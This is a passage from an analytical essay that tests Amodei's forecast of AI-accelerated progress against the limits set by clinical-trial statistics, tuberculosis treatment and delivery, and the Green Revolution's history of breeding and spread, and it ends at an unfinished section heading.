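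But researchers discovered xanomeline's effect on hallucinations only because people with Alzheimer's had taken it. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that better candidates wouldn't make trials a formality, because trials teach researchers about the disease as well as confirming that a drug works. Even if an AI predicted with certainty that its drug was safe and effective, doctors would have no good reason to be as certain until similar predictions had repeatedly come true in patients.

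## How long testing in people must take

Amodei's forecast for medicine assumes that researchers could test a very effective drug in about a year. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that trials are slow mostly because researchers have to evaluate drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so only a very large trial can show whether patients benefit. He expects drugs with a large effect to get through trials much faster, and gives the Covid-19 vaccines as an example.

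Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and more plentiful, disagrees with Amodei in her Asimov Press critique. She thinks he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed, and she gives osteoporosis as a counterexample. She quotes him as saying in an interview that trials will take one year. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that figure, and Amodei said only that trials would go much faster, "but not infinitely fast". The one-year figure does appear in Amodei's essay, however, so it is still fair for her to challenge it.

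### From a genetic sequence to a vaccine in eleven months

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–12 January | Chinese authorities share the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalise the sequence of their vaccine |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 27 July | Pfizer and BioNTech start the main trial of theirs |
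| 14 November | Last day covered by the results of that trial |
| 11 December | The FDA authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine for emergency use |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises Moderna's |

Vaccines normally take a decade or more. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 340 days from final design to authorisation, and 277 of those days were spent testing it in people. The design was ready about two days after the virus's sequence became available, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved only those two days. But earlier research on the related diseases SARS and MERS had already identified the protein to target, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*. AI might have shortened that research by years.

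The Pfizer–BioNTech trial randomly assigned 43,548 people to receive the vaccine or a salt-water placebo. Among those with no sign of an earlier infection, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with Covid-19 at least a week after the second dose, so the vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases. Moderna's trial of 30,420 volunteers had a very similar result, with 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group.

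Both trials finished quickly because the disease was widespread. At the rate observed in Pfizer's placebo group, about 7 per cent of unvaccinated people would have fallen ill within a year. Pfizer's researchers therefore had their 170 cases after counting illnesses for an average of only six or seven weeks per person.

The companies also overlapped steps they would normally do in sequence. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, they combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and started large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. Some trials overlapped with animal studies. Companies usually avoid overlapping steps because most candidates fail, and building a factory for a failed vaccine wastes money.

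Governments took over much of that risk. The US government gave Moderna $483 million for its early trials and $472 million for the later ones, and Germany gave Pfizer's partner BioNTech $445 million (*Perceptions of the safety, development, and approval process*). The US government ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion on 22 July, five days before the main trial began (*Monoclonal antibodies for COVID-19 therapy and SARS-CoV-2 detection*). Moderna got a similar order worth up to $1.5 billion (*Rethinking Innovation in Drugs*).

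### What decides the size of a trial

A trial that compares how often people fall ill, break a bone or die learns mainly from those events. Someone who takes part for three years and stays well adds very little. Statisticians therefore start by working out how many events they need, and a common approximation for two groups of equal size is:

events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the rate at which events happen in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group. It is 0.5 for a drug that halves the risk and 0.8 for one that cuts the risk by a fifth. The 1.96 means that a useless drug would appear to have an effect only 5 per cent of the time. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size.

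A trial needs about 65 events to detect a drug that halves the risk, and about 630 to detect one that cuts it by a fifth. If a drug did nothing, each event would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. With 65 events, a drug that halves the risk should produce a split of about 22 to 43, which a fair coin would rarely match. A drug that cuts the risk by a fifth should produce a split of about 29 to 36, which often happens by chance, so it takes hundreds of events to detect the smaller effect.

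For a vaccine as strong as Pfizer's, the formula gives only four events. It isn't reliable for such small numbers, and the trial had to meet a higher standard anyway, by showing that the vaccine prevented more than 30 per cent of cases. For a vaccine that really prevents 60 per cent, that takes about 100 cases. (The ratio in the formula becomes 0.4 ÷ 0.7.)

The number of people a trial needs depends on how common the events are. Researchers count in person-years, so 1,000 people followed for three years count as 3,000 person-years. The person-years in the table are the number of events needed divided by the average rate of events in the two groups.

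| Yearly risk in the comparison group | Drug halves the risk | Drug cuts the risk by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3% (Covid-19 in Pfizer's placebo group) | 1,200 person-years | 9,600 person-years |
| 2% | 4,300 | 35,000 |
| 1% | 8,700 | 70,000 |
| 0.1% | 87,000 | 700,000 |

This supports Amodei's main point. In every row, the weaker drug needs about eight times as many person-years as the stronger one. Researchers don't have to know in advance which kind of drug they have, because they can plan a large trial, look at the results partway through and stop early if the benefit is overwhelming. Teslo acknowledges that trials can stop early but doesn't think this is a general solution.

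Amodei also thinks the mRNA vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months. That is roughly how long it would have taken just to prove that they worked. Suppose all 36,000 people in a trial had received their first dose on the same day. They would have received the second dose three weeks later, and researchers would have started counting cases a week after that. In the following month, about 110 people in the placebo group would have fallen ill, which is more than enough to show a benefit. But researchers would have had to skip the small trials that settled the dose, and they would have known much less about side effects.

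### Good rats and rare fractures

Amodei hopes that AI will produce better animal and cell models for many diseases. Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, mostly in women after the menopause, has had an unusually good animal model for years. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as these women do, and drugs that protect the rats usually work in people. According to Teslo, 83.7 per cent of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with about 58 per cent for all diseases.

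Yet Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development. She blames the trials, which typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Even people with weak bones don't break them often, and many fractures depend on things a drug can't change, such as a fall on the stairs. If 2 per cent of the comparison group have a relevant fracture each year and the new drug prevents a fifth of them, the trial needs 35,000 person-years of follow-up, according to the table, or about 11,700 people for three years.

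Better predictions would save little of this money. If each trial costs $750 million and 83.7 per cent succeed, a company spends about $900 million on trials for each success. A rat test that perfectly predicted results in people, or an AI that never chose a bad drug, would reduce that to $750 million.

The trials may not be the only reason for the lack of new drugs. Cheap osteoporosis pills already work reasonably well, so a new one has to be much better before anyone will pay much for it. These pills also make trials bigger, because researchers have to compare a new drug with the standard treatment. The difference between two effective drugs is usually smaller than the difference between a drug and nothing, so detecting it takes more patients.

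Osteoporosis is strong evidence that a drug almost certain to work can still need a very long trial, but it is weaker evidence against Amodei, whose argument is about drugs with large effects. Tests in rats predict whether a drug will help, but a drug that passes them may still help only a little. A drug that halved the fracture rate compared with today's treatments would need only 4,300 person-years of testing, so a trial could follow 4,300 women for one year if the drug worked from the first day.

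### When more patients can't replace more years

Many drugs take time to work. A drug that slowly builds bone prevents few fractures in its first months, so a one-year trial would miss most of its benefit, even with 35,000 women. A drug to slow ageing would take even longer to show an effect.

An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. Suppose AI discovers a drug that halves the speed of ageing. After a year of treatment, a patient's body would be six months younger than without the drug, and the patient's risk of dying would be only about 4 per cent lower. A one-year trial in people in their mid-seventies, about 3 per cent of whom die each year, would need more than two million participants. An eight-year trial would need only about 4,000, because by the end the treated group's death rate would be almost 30 per cent lower than the untreated group's.

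Teslo expects trials of drugs against ageing to take decades, which looks too pessimistic for a drug this powerful in people this old. Decades would be realistic for a weaker drug, or for one that people had to start taking at 40. But even eight years of testing would take up most of the period in which Amodei expects a century of medical progress.

Researchers could test for better health instead of longer life, but they would first have to agree on what to measure. Sherry Zhang of the Buck Institute, an ageing research centre, says in The Scientist's *The Translatability Gap* that clinicians, policymakers and patients have different definitions of "healthspan", the years a person spends in good health. Her colleague Nathan Price adds that AI tools are improving exponentially, but the ability to run safety trials is not.

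### Side effects that are rare or late

The need to show that a very good drug is safe may set the minimum length of its trial. If a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000 and 3,000 people take it, there is still a 5 per cent chance that none of them will be harmed. Statisticians generalise this as the rule of three. If none of n people has a particular side effect, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/n.

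Pfizer's trial followed about 19,000 vaccinated people for long enough to be useful, so a side effect that none of them had was probably rarer than about one in 6,300. That was excellent for a trial, but only in 2021, after millions of people had received the mRNA vaccines, did doctors recognise that the vaccines occasionally inflame the heart, mainly in young men. Researchers would need to give a drug to 300,000 people to rule out a harm that affects one in 100,000.

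A drug with a large effect makes this problem worse, because a smaller trial is enough to prove that it works. If an osteoporosis drug can be proven to work in 4,300 women, only about 2,150 of them receive it, and the trial can't rule out a harm that affects one in 800. Doctors may accept such uncertainty for a drug that saves people from a deadly cancer, but they would be much less willing to for a pill that healthy people take for decades.

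Enrolling more people in a trial helps to find rare harms, but not harms that take years to appear. If a drug causes cancer after five years, a one-year trial won't detect it, even with a million people. The comparison with a placebo can also end early if the treatment works. Pfizer had planned to follow the volunteers in its Covid-19 vaccine trial for two years, but once the vaccine had clearly worked, the researchers could not ethically keep it from the placebo group.

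For diseases whose outcomes appear quickly, regulators could approve a very effective drug after a year of testing and keep monitoring for late harms, as they did with the Covid-19 vaccines. That makes Amodei's estimate plausible for many infections and perhaps for some aggressive cancers, but it is close to the best case. Moderna's vaccine took nine months from the first injection to authorisation, during a pandemic and with governments paying much of the cost.

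### Measuring something that changes sooner

One way to shorten a trial is to use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome that matters to patients. An osteoporosis trial, for example, could measure bone density instead of counting fractures. In a trial with 11,700 women, a comparison of fractures depends on the 630 or so who break a bone, whereas changes in bone density can be measured in every woman, so a much smaller and shorter trial could be enough.

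It is hard to know whether the measurement can be trusted. In a trial published in 1990, American doctors gave sodium fluoride to women with osteoporosis. Bone density in their spines rose by about a third over four years, but the denser bone was no stronger. The women had about as many new spinal fractures as the placebo group and more fractures elsewhere.

Qualifying bone density as a surrogate for fractures took 12 years and meant comparing the two across many trials. Teslo says the causes of the delay were practical rather than scientific. Different companies owned the trial data, the route to approval was long and obscure, and nobody had much reason to pay for a measurement that every competitor could then use. AI could analyse the combined data quickly, but only after the companies agreed to share it.

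Amodei thinks a reliable marker of ageing may be the most important thing needed to extend human life. He adds that it must stay reliable when researchers target it. Fluoride is a good example of how a marker can fail that test. A marker that tracks ageing in untreated people might stop doing so in people who take a drug designed to improve their score on it.

Researchers studying an infection can run a challenge trial, in which they deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for natural cases. They already do this for malaria, as Dattani and Trefethen discuss. If 80 per cent of unprotected volunteers catch the disease, a trial of about 100 people is enough to detect the effect of a vaccine that halves the risk, and the results may arrive within weeks. But doctors can run such trials only when the infection is mild or they have a dependable treatment for it. The volunteers are usually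 young and healthy, so the vaccine might work less well in older people. With only 50 people vaccinated, researchers can't use the rule of three to exclude a serious harm that affects one in 20. They also can't run challenge trials for cancer or dementia, because it would be unethical to give either disease to a volunteer.

### Waiting for the body and waiting for the paperwork

No reform can shorten the time a bone takes to heal or a tumour takes to return. AI and better rules could greatly reduce the time spent on administration, such as preparing applications, negotiating with hospitals, writing reports and waiting for decisions. AI can also help find suitable patients, but recruitment still depends on how many there are and whether they agree to take part.

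In an example from John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, Claude took five minutes to write a clinical study report, which sets out a trial's statistics and side effects and normally takes about nine weeks to write. A person then spent a few days checking it. That saves about eight weeks, or 5 per cent of a three-year trial.

Savings at every step would add up to much more. Suppose a Phase 3 trial takes a year to set up and fill, follows its patients for three years, and needs another year for analysis and approval. Eliminating all the administrative time would cut the total from five years to three, making the trial about 1.7 times as fast. That would be very valuable to patients, but three years is still far from Amodei's one year. If the patients needed only three months of follow-up, the same reforms would cut the total from two and a quarter years to three months.

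Australia has a simpler system for starting early trials. A research ethics committee reviews the plan, and the company then notifies the regulator instead of asking its permission. The regulator can still inspect the trial or stop it. In the United States, a company usually needs both an ethics review and an application to the FDA. Teslo reports that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug in about half the time, though she bases this on informal interviews with people in the industry. She wants the United States to adopt a similar system for most small-molecule drugs and keep stricter checks for risky treatments such as new gene therapies.

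Starting a trial sooner directly saves a few months for one drug. Teslo cares more about what researchers could learn from a faster series of small trials, because AI models need data from people to predict what will happen in people. If each round takes 18 months and a quicker start cuts that to 15, researchers can complete eight rounds in ten years instead of six.

The FDA has begun to shorten its part of the process. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision within one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Later that year its leaders proposed a route for custom-made treatments of rare genetic diseases, in which good results in a few successive patients could be enough for approval. Doctors know well what happens to such patients without treatment, so a large improvement can be convincing even without a comparison group. This route could remove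 the need for a large trial, but only for a small group of diseases, while the vouchers save only administrative time.

Amodei worried on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI would discover drugs so fast that the approval process would get "jammed up", and suggested that drugs with very clear benefits might not need all the rules designed for drugs that barely work. Regulators could use simpler rules once a trial had shown a large effect, but they can't tell before the trial which drugs will have one.

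Until the slow trials get shorter, AI may widen the gap between diseases with fast trials and those with slow ones. Companies prefer trials that finish early, partly because a drug's patent keeps running while they wait. Teslo cites economic research from 2015 that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA accepts surrogate endpoints in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research investment. Some of that difference may have other causes, but the same research estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 per cent. If AI produced a thousand good candidates at once, companies would probably test the ones for fast-moving diseases first and leave many of those for osteoporosis and ageing untested.

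## Tuberculosis, a curable disease that still kills

A drug that has passed its trials still has to reach patients, which is premise 5. Amodei worries less about this step than about the trials. In his 2024 essay, he calls drug development too cumbersome but says people generally get and use a medicine once it exists. Tuberculosis is a hard test of that view. Doctors have been able to cure it since the 1950s, yet it still kills more people than any other disease caused by a single infectious agent.

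Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease, mostly of the lungs, that spreads through the air. The usual cure is a combination of antibiotics taken for six months. *WHO report* (Smith, 2026) summarises the figures the World Health Organization (WHO) published in November. About 10.6 million people fell ill in 2025 and 1.13 million died. Deaths were 35 per cent lower than in 2015, but the WHO had aimed for a 75 per cent reduction. New cases per head fell by 14 per cent, against a target of 50 per cent.

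Amodei could fairly point out that most patients do get the medicine. Treatment has saved an estimated 86 million lives since 2000, according to Tribune Online's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026).

### Where patients drop out

Many people with tuberculosis never go to a clinic. India has about a quarter of the world's cases, and a national survey there found that nearly half of the people with the disease had no symptoms (Hindustan Times' *Global TB Report 2026* (2026)). About 64 per cent of the people surveyed who had possible symptoms of tuberculosis had not sought care.

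The next loss is at diagnosis. Health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million people in 2025, leaving 2.2 million undiagnosed or unreported. Private doctors treated some of these people without reporting them, but nobody knows how many. Only 59 per cent of newly diagnosed patients had a recommended rapid test as their first test. The old method, examining coughed-up mucus under a microscope, misses many cases and can't detect drug resistance.

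Some patients then get a diagnosis but no treatment, often because the result arrives after they have gone home. The WHO's yearly figures don't show this well for ordinary tuberculosis. MacPherson and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in 2014 and found that between 4 and 38 per cent of diagnosed patients never started treatment.

About 90 per cent of those who start treatment for ordinary tuberculosis complete it successfully. The others die, don't respond, stop early or lose touch with the clinic. Patients often feel well long before the six-month course ends, and travel and lost wages can make continuing expensive even where the pills are free. In 41 national surveys, an average of 47 per cent of affected households had costs above a fifth of their yearly income.

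The WHO warns that patients who stop treatment early can develop drug-resistant bacteria and pass them on. In 2025, an estimated 370,000 people developed tuberculosis resistant to rifampicin, the most effective standard drug. Multiplying the WHO's rates gives a rough estimate of how many patients get through every stage of care.

| | All tuberculosis | Rifampicin-resistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who fell ill in 2025 | 10.6 million | 370,000 |
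| Diagnosed and reported | 79% | – |
| Started treatment | – | 42% |
| Success rate once treated | about 90% | about 70% |
| Successfully treated, as a share of all who fell ill | about 71% | about 29% |

The figures in the first column are too high if many diagnosed patients never start treatment, and too low if private doctors cure many patients whose cases go unreported. The success rates also come from patients who started treatment in earlier years.

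Reaching more tuberculosis patients would help more than curing a larger share of those already reached. If AI invented a drug that cured everyone who took it, but health services reached the same patients as now, the share successfully treated would rise from 71 to 79 per cent. Reaching everybody with today's drugs would raise it to 90 per cent. The same is true of resistant tuberculosis, where the perfect drug would raise the share from 29 to 42 per cent and reaching everybody with today's drugs would raise it to 70 per cent.

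### Shorter treatment and simpler tests

That calculation leaves out the additional patients a better drug might bring in. Treatment for resistant tuberculosis used to take up to 20 months, but doctors now have six-month combinations. The share of treated patients who received one rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2025. This fast progress supports Amodei's view that health services adopt a clearly better medicine.

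Preventive treatment is a less encouraging case. Doctors can give it to people who carry the bacteria but aren't ill, and researchers have shortened the course from six months to one or three. In 2025 it reached 60 per cent of people starting treatment for HIV, but only 26 per cent of people who lived with a tuberculosis patient. People starting HIV treatment are already in a clinic, whereas someone has to go and find the people in a tuberculosis patient's household, however short the course is. They feel well and may see no reason to take pills.

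A simpler test could do more. Many children, and many adults without symptoms, can't cough up the sputum that most tests need. A cheap mouth-swab test that gave a result within minutes would let a nurse start treatment during the same visit, instead of relying on the patient to come back. AI could plausibly help invent one.

Someone would still have to pay for tests and nurses. Spending on tuberculosis services reached $6.6 billion in 2025, 30 per cent of the $22 billion a year that the WHO wants by 2027 (Shetty, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*, 2026). Funding from foreign donors fell by 14 per cent that year. In 2025 the WHO warned that funding cuts could cause up to two million extra deaths over a decade (UN News, *TB cases fall for first time since pandemic*, 2025). So far the WHO has seen no clear harm in the data countries have reported, partly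 because governments spent more of their own money.

India's experience also suggests that some of the gains come from outside medicine. Deaths there fell by 38 per cent between 2015 and 2025. In Hindustan Times' *Only political will and domestic funding can end global TB epidemic* (2026), Urvashi Singh, who used to help run the national programme, gives part of the credit to cash payments that help patients eat properly during treatment and to the search for patients who haven't come forward.

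### Software that reads chest X-rays

AI already helps find people with tuberculosis. An X-ray can show lung damage before a patient notices symptoms, but many clinics have nobody trained to read one. Since 2021 the WHO has recommended software as an alternative to a human reader for people aged 15 and over. The software scores each image, and people with high scores go on to a laboratory test.

Qin and colleagues (2021) tested five of these programs on X-rays of almost 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and all five did better than a group of local radiologists. With the threshold set to catch 90 per cent of tuberculosis patients, the best program correctly cleared about 74 per cent of the people without the disease. If ten in 1,000 people had tuberculosis, this program would flag nine of them, miss one, and also flag about 257 people without the disease. The laboratory would then need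 to run about 266 tests instead of 1,000. Many of the people in Dhaka already had symptoms, so the accuracy could be different when whole villages are screened.

More accurate reading matters only if more patients get treated. MacPherson and colleagues (2021) tested this in a randomised trial among adults with a cough at a clinic in Malawi. Within eight weeks, 5 of 473 patients given usual care had started tuberculosis treatment, compared with 8 of 492 also offered an HIV test and 15 of 497 offered both the test and an X-ray read by software. The typical wait for treatment was 11 days with usual care and one day with the X-ray. These numbers are small, but they suggest the software can get more people treated, and sooner, when a clinic acts on the result immediately.

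India uses portable X-ray machines with such software on a large scale. Between December 2024 and March 2026, its tuberculosis campaign screened more than 280 million people, and the country registered 3.9 million patients. India registers over 2.5 million in a normal year, so most of these patients would probably have been diagnosed without the campaign. Nearly 1.3 million of them had no symptoms, which is better evidence that the campaign reached people whom clinics would have missed. But the campaign also used more laboratory tests and more staff, so nobody can say how many of those patients the software found.

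### A vaccine that waited for a sponsor

The only licensed vaccine against tuberculosis, BCG, is more than 100 years old. It protects small children against severe disease, but the protection fades. The leading candidate for adults is M72/AS01E, which the British company GSK developed. It combines a protein made from two parts of the bacterium with an adjuvant, a substance that strengthens the immune response.

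GSK tested the vaccine in 3,575 adults in Kenya, South Africa and Zambia who carried the bacteria but weren't ill. Over three years, 13 people in the vaccine group and 26 in the placebo group developed active tuberculosis of the lungs, so the vaccine prevented about half of the cases. With so few cases, the true reduction could have been anywhere from 2 to 74 per cent. GSK published the final results in October 2019. The Phase 3 trial started in March 2024, almost four and a half years later.

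Some of that time went on useful work. GSK licensed the vaccine to the Gates Medical Research Institute, a non-profit, in 2020. The institute then had to test it in people with HIV and prepare trial sites during the Covid-19 pandemic. But the large trial also needed a sponsor. GSK chose not to run it, and the Gates Foundation and the British charity Wellcome did not announce the money to pay for it, about $550 million, until June 2023. ProPublica reported that year that GSK had put more profitable vaccines first, including one for shingles that uses the same adjuvant. GSK denied that its commitment to global health had weakened.

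The WHO estimates that a vaccine this effective could save 8.5 million lives over 25 years, or about 340,000 a year on average, according to The Indian Express' *Gates MRI, SII tie-up for manufacture TB vaccine candidate*. The trial costs about $65 per life saved, so it would be very good value even if the vaccine had only a one in four chance of working. It was a poor investment for a company because most of the people who would benefit can't pay much.

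An AI system could have written the trial plan in an afternoon, but someone would still have had to provide the $550 million. The optimists' best answer is that a stronger candidate would have attracted money sooner. Funding a candidate with 90 per cent efficacy would have been much less of a gamble than funding one whose efficacy might have been 2 per cent, although patients would have been no more able to pay for it.

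Once it was funded, the trial took only 13 months to enroll 20,000 people at 54 sites in five countries. It can't produce its main result until enough of them fall ill, and it had not reported one by late 2026. The Serum Institute of India expects to invest more than $100 million of its own money in preparing to manufacture the vaccine before anyone knows whether it works. Gavi's *New “blockbuster” tuberculosis vaccines could save seven million lives by 2050* (2026) forecasts the first new vaccines from 2029. Experts who saw the earlier trial had already expected a long wait, with 2028 the soonest that M72 could be widely available (The Swaddle's *In Major Breakthrough, Experimental TB Vaccine First to Show Success*).

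Approval won't guarantee a fast rollout either. Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, warns in the release carried by allAfrica (2026) that countries may lack the money. Manufacturers that can't predict demand may also build too few factories.

### Why smallpox was easier

Amodei's best precedent for delivery is the campaign against smallpox, which he cites. The disease killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century, and the WHO declared it eradicated in 1980. He thinks AI could plan such campaigns better than people do. The smallpox campaign had four big advantages.

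- **A vaccine that survived heat.** Freeze-dried smallpox vaccine lasted for a month at 37°C, so health workers could carry it to villages without refrigerators. One dose protected people for years, and volunteers could quickly learn to give it with a simple two-pronged needle.
- **No animal host.** Once people stopped infecting each other, the virus had nowhere to survive.
- **Visible symptoms.** Almost everyone who could spread smallpox had an obvious rash. Health workers could show villagers a photograph, find the patients and vaccinate the people around them.
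- **International funding.** The whole campaign from 1967 cost about $300 million, and roughly a third of that came from abroad. The Soviet Union and the United States, in the middle of the Cold War, both donated vaccine.

A tuberculosis infection can stay dormant for decades. Roughly a quarter of the world's people have been infected, and 5 to 10 per cent of those with a dormant infection eventually fall ill. Even if a vaccine stopped every new infection tomorrow, people would keep falling ill for most of a lifetime unless the vaccine also kept dormant infections from becoming active. M72 seems to do this about half of the time.

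Optimists reply that AI could produce something far better than M72, and that a good enough product makes delivery much easier. The BCG vaccine is evidence for this, since a baby needs only one injection and more than eight in ten of the world's infants get it, including in many very poor countries. A single-dose cure would end the problem of unfinished treatment. Doctors would still have to find the patients, unless the cure were safe and cheap enough to give to a whole village without testing anyone.

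The history of smallpox supports this reply only in part. Earlier vaccines spoiled in the heat, which would have made eradication in the tropics much harder. But the freeze-dried vaccine existed by the mid-1950s, and the WHO's first eradication campaign, which began in 1959, had too little money and too few staff. More than ten million people a year were still catching smallpox in 1967, when the WHO started again with a proper budget. The last natural case came ten years later. So a very good product did make eradication possible within a decade, but only once governments paid for its use, which took another decade.

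A new tuberculosis vaccine would also have to reach adolescents and adults, who don't have routine vaccination appointments as babies do for BCG. M72 needs two doses. Gavi expects demand from low- and middle-income countries to average 86 million courses a year. At that rate, a rollout that began in 2029 would take almost 12 years, until around 2041, to vaccinate a billion people.

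## The Green Revolution, a past jump in harvests

India and Pakistan released short-stemmed wheat varieties in 1965, and by 1970 South Asian farmers had planted nearly 10 million hectares of high-yielding wheat. The American aid official William Gaud coined the name Green Revolution in 1968, and it now covers the spread of similar varieties of wheat, rice and maize through much of Asia and Latin America. This is the best historical example of research making hunger easier to reduce within years, and Amodei hopes AI will bring about another Green Revolution.

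### Why shorter plants gave more grain

Nitrogen fertiliser makes wheat produce more grain, but traditional varieties had tall, weak stalks. A heavily fertilised crop often fell over before the harvest, and much of the grain rotted or was hard to gather. Semi-dwarf varieties have shorter, stiffer stalks that stay upright, and they put less of their energy into straw and more into grain. If a hectare produces ten tonnes of plant, increasing the share that is grain from 35 to 50 per cent raises the harvest from 3.5 tonnes to five.

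The short stalks came from Norin 10, a wheat that Japanese breeders had released in 1935. Norman Borlaug, an American plant scientist working in Mexico, crossed its descendants with local wheats that resisted rust, a fungal disease. He selected the short plants by eye and didn't need to know how the trait worked. Biologists didn't identify the genes responsible until 1999.

### The years of breeding and the years of spread

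Most of the dates below come from Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, an economic study of the Green Revolution.

| Year | Wheat |
|---|---|
| 1948 | Borlaug's programme releases its first rust-resistant variety in Mexico |
| Mid-1950s | Work on semi-dwarf wheat begins |
| 1962 | Mexican farmers get the first semi-dwarf varieties |
| 1963 | Borlaug takes seed to India |
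| 1965 | India and Pakistan release semi-dwarf varieties |
| 1970 | New varieties cover nearly 10 million hectares in South Asia |
| 1977–78 | They cover twice that area, about two thirds of the region's wheat land |

Breeding and early testing therefore took about ten years, and the spread to two thirds of the land took another 12 or 13. Borlaug had already sped up the breeding by growing two generations a year, one in the Mexican lowlands in winter and another in the highlands in summer. This is an example of premise 4, because the breeding took half as long even though wheat ripened no faster.

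Mexico's wheat harvests rose before the semi-dwarf varieties arrived. The country became self-sufficient in wheat in 1956, according to the Nobel Prize organisation's *Norman Borlaug*, so rust resistance, fertiliser and irrigation must have been enough to achieve this. Average yields roughly doubled twice, from about 0.75 tonnes a hectare in the mid-1940s to about three tonnes by 1970.

India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed in 1966. Its wheat production rose from 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 17 million in 1968, according to the World Food Prize Foundation, which awards a prize that Borlaug created. The 1965 harvest was a good one, before the droughts, so measuring from it doesn't exaggerate the gain. Pakistan's production rose from about 4.6 million tonnes in 1965 to 7.3 million in 1970. New World Encyclopedia's *Norman Borlaug* overstates the gains when it says that yields nearly doubled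 in both countries between 1965 and 1970. India's yield rose from about 0.9 tonnes a hectare to 1.2, and some of the extra wheat came from planting more land.

Progress in rice was even faster. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) opened in the Philippines in 1960, crossed its first high-yielding varieties in 1962 and sent them to national programmes in 1965. Its breeders soon averaged more than 2,500 crosses a year, compared with the few dozen that India's whole national programme had been making. But IR8, the first variety to spread widely, came from one of the earliest crosses, so choosing good parents seems to have mattered more than the number of attempts.

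Seed also has an advantage over medicine because it copies itself. Farmers sow roughly 100 kilograms of wheat per hectare, so India's 18,000 tonnes could plant about 180,000 hectares. At two tonnes per hectare, the harvest would provide enough seed for 3.6 million hectares the following year. The research centres gave their varieties away, and farmers sold or gave the seed to their neighbours.

### Water, fertiliser and a guaranteed price

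Seed alone would have achieved much less, because semi-dwarf wheat needs fertiliser to show its advantage, and fertiliser does little in dry soil. Borlaug listed seed, fertiliser, credit and irrigation together, and said that once they were in place it was "surprising how rapidly change can come about". The World Food Prize Foundation gives these figures for Asia.

| | 1960 | 1970 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
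| Wheat land with new varieties | 0% | 20% | 84% |
| Rice land with new varieties | 0% | 20% | 74% |
| Irrigated land (million hectares) | 87 | 106 | 175 |
| Fertiliser used (million tonnes) | 2 | 10 | 70 |
| Grain produced (million tonnes) | 309 | 463 | 962 |

By the end of the first decade, grain production had risen by half, but the new varieties covered only a fifth of the wheat and rice land. To account for the whole increase, they would have had to yield about three and a half times as much as the old ones. Their average yield was far lower than that, so much of the early gain must have come from other sources, such as more fertiliser and water on old varieties, more farmland and China's recovery from the famine that began in 1959.

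Farmers also needed credit, because they had to buy fertiliser months before they could sell any grain, and they needed to know that a big harvest wouldn't ruin the price. In 1965 India set up a state corporation to buy grain and a commission to recommend prices. The Green Revolution met premise 5 partly because powerful governments were afraid. India's government had strong reasons to act, since the country had relied on American grain since the 1950s and two droughts soon made it more dependent. The United States feared that hungry peasants would turn to communism, which Gollin and colleagues think helps explain why it paid for rice and wheat research.

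### What economists credit to the new varieties

Gollin and colleagues try to separate the effect of the varieties from everything else that was changing by using the fact that international centres released new varieties of different crops in different years. If a country's wheat yields start to rise faster than its millet yields just after new wheats become available, good weather or a better government is an unlikely explanation, because either should have helped both crops.

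They then combine these effects with what each country grew beforehand. Suppose a country's harvest is half wheat and half cassava, and new varieties raise wheat yields by 60 per cent and cassava yields by 10 per cent. The country's predicted gain is the average, 35 per cent. Comparing countries with large and small predicted gains shows how incomes responded.

In a sample of 90 developing countries, the new varieties raised food crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. That is about 0.8 per cent a year, and even for the crops that gained most, the new varieties added only 1.3 percentage points to annual yield growth. The change was sudden in the irrigated plains of India and Pakistan, but across the developing world as a whole, yields rose steadily for decades.

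Gollin and colleagues also estimate that if the Green Revolution had started ten years later, income per person in these countries would have been 17 per cent lower in 2010. They estimate that the population would have been 223 million larger, because the higher incomes the Green Revolution brought led parents to have fewer children. The income figure is less certain than the yield figure, because many of the countries that depended on rice were in East and South-East Asia, where incomes also grew quickly for other reasons, such as exports.

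In an earlier version of their paper, Gollin and colleagues also found that the new varieties lowered mortality. Von der Goltz and colleagues (2020) studied this more directly, using records of about 600,000 births in 37 countries. They compared places and years in which the new varieties had spread to different degrees, and estimated that the varieties cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from about 18 per cent.

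Ten years is also a plausible guess at how much time better thinking could have saved. Norin 10 had existed for almost 20 years before Borlaug used it, and an AI that knew every crop variety in the world might have suggested the cross in the 1940s. The gain would probably have been smaller than 17 per cent, because Asia had little fertiliser then.

### Why Africa gained less, and what the harvests cost

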